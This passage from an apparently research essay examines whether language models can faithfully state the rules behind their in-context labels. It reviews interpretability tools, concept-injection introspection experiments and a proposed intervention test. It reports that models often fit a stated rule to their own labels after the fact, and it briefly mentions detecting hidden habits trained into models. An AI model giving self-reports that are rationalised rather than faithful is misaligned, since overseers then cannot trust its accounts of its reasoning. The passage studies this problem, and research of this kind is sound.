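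The evidence is weaker than that, because the copies that changed the label for "not a circle" were in early layers, at the words describing the new object, and may have changed what the model took the object to be. Even a model that reports its rule perfectly should change its label but state the same rule if it mistakes a square for a circle. A better test would look for copies that change the labels of many different objects in the way a new rule would.

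Two simpler experiments are more informative. When the researchers replaced the new object with another that should get the same label, the stated rule changed about 80% of the time. When they switched the label the model had just given, for example from True to False, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. If the model were reporting a settled rule, changing the object shouldn't change the report. The second result suggests the model treated its own label as another example and produced a rule to fit it.

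It would help to know how often the stated rule changes when nothing else changes, because a small model may word its answer differently each time. The report also found that small models were bad at labelling and stating the rule in the same answer, so the result may not apply to GPT-4, let alone to newer models.

### Turning internal activity into text

An experimenter can use a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, instead of asking the model for its rule. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activity at a given word. The third tool is a sparse autoencoder with automatically generated descriptions of its features.

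The researchers tested the tools on mistakes and oddities that models produce in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a line of code that picks a random number using two values named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the mistake. For each case, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could use one of the tools up to five times.

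None of the tools improved the predictions. This was also true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better ways to use the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

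A rule is a connection of this kind. If a tool lists "lizard" and "True" among the active concepts, that doesn't show that the model answers True because of the lizard, since both words are already in the prompt. The tools have done better at exposing hidden habits that researchers trained into a model, where the concept that reveals the habit isn't in the prompt. They may therefore be more useful for rules learned in training than for rules in the examples.

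A tool can also infer the rule itself, by recovering the examples from the model's activity and working out what they have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that standard tests of such tools can be solved without access to the model's internal activity. A fair test would therefore check whether a second language model, given only the text of the prompt, describes the rule as well as the tool does.

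### What introspection experiments show

If a report depends on the model's internal state, changing that state should change the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this in Claude models by concept injection. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity while asking it about dust and subtracted its average activity when asked about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

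At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

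Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of explaining a label. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of its own output therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as the text it could read.

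Singh and colleagues argue that a model that detects an injection may only be noticing that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models failed to tell the two manipulations apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. A general sense that something is unusual wouldn't tell a model which concept was injected, though the model might name the right one simply because the injection makes it more likely to mention that concept.

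Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that resembles the ones on stated rules. In that experiment, Llama models saw sentences with labels derived from the models' own internal activity, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that predicting the labels didn't require access to that activity, because a simple classifier did as well or better using only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. When they chose labels that still depended on internal activity but no longer corresponded to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The models had apparently learned a rule about the sentences, as they would from any other labelled examples.

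The injection experiments show that a report can sometimes depend on internal activity. They don't show that a model can report a rule. "Dust" is a single concept, while a rule connects a property of the input to a label. Injection also puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

### Altering what drives the labels

Combining these methods could separate a report from an inference. The experimenter would alter the internal feature that drives the labels, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the stated rule changes. Nobody seems to have run this full test. Binder and colleagues came close when they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning, but they asked it about single answers rather than rules. The Brown report compared labels with stated rules, but didn't find an alteration that changed the rule the model was using.

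It could work as follows:

1. Build a prompt whose examples fit two rules. For instance, every True string contains "lizard" and ends in a digit, and no False string does either.
2. Have the model label strings with only one of the two properties, to see which rule it follows. Suppose it follows the word.
3. Find an alteration to its internal activity that makes it follow the digit instead, and confirm this on new strings.
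4. Make the same alteration in a separate prompt with the same examples, and ask the model how it decides on a label.
5. Repeat this with many prompts and pairs of rules, and count how often the stated rule changes.

An outsider reading the prompt has no reason to change their answer, because the text is the same and both rules still fit it. If the model's answer switches from the word to the digit when its labels do, the answer depends on something that also controls the labels. If the answer stays the same, the stated rule must come from something else. The question has to be about the model's own labelling, because a question about the pattern in the examples has the same correct answers before and after the labels switch.

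It matters where the experimenter alters the model, because the two prompts share only the examples. A change at the last word of the labelling prompt, where Thavarasa and Sukumar found the result of the test, has no counterpart in the prompt that asks for the rule. A change at the examples affects both prompts, but it might make the model misread the examples and infer a different rule from the misreading. The experimenter can check for this by asking the altered model to copy out the examples. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models could repeat a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected into it. The experimenter could instead switch off particular attention heads in both prompts.

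An alteration that activates the model's representation of digits could also make it mention digits, whatever its labels depend on. The experimenter therefore needs a second alteration that makes the model just as likely as the first does to mention digits in unrelated answers, but doesn't change its labels. Suppose the model states the digit rule in 5 of 100 prompts normally and in 80 after the alteration that changes its labels. If it also states the rule in about 80 after the second alteration, it is doing so only because its representation of digits is active. If it states the rule in about 10, the stated rule does depend on what drives the labels.

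A positive result wouldn't establish introspection in Singh and colleagues' strict sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. Their example is a program that prints a warning whenever some internal value passes a threshold. The warning depends on the program's state, but the program isn't monitoring itself in any richer sense. Someone who wants to rely on a stated rule doesn't need strict introspection, only for the rule to change when the labelling does.

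The test requires access to a model's internal activity. Outside researchers can run it on open models, but running it on the leading closed ones would depend on the companies that make them. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model, outsiders can try a weaker version of the test. They train one copy to follow the word and another to follow the digit, using only labels, and then ask both copies about the same ambiguous prompt.
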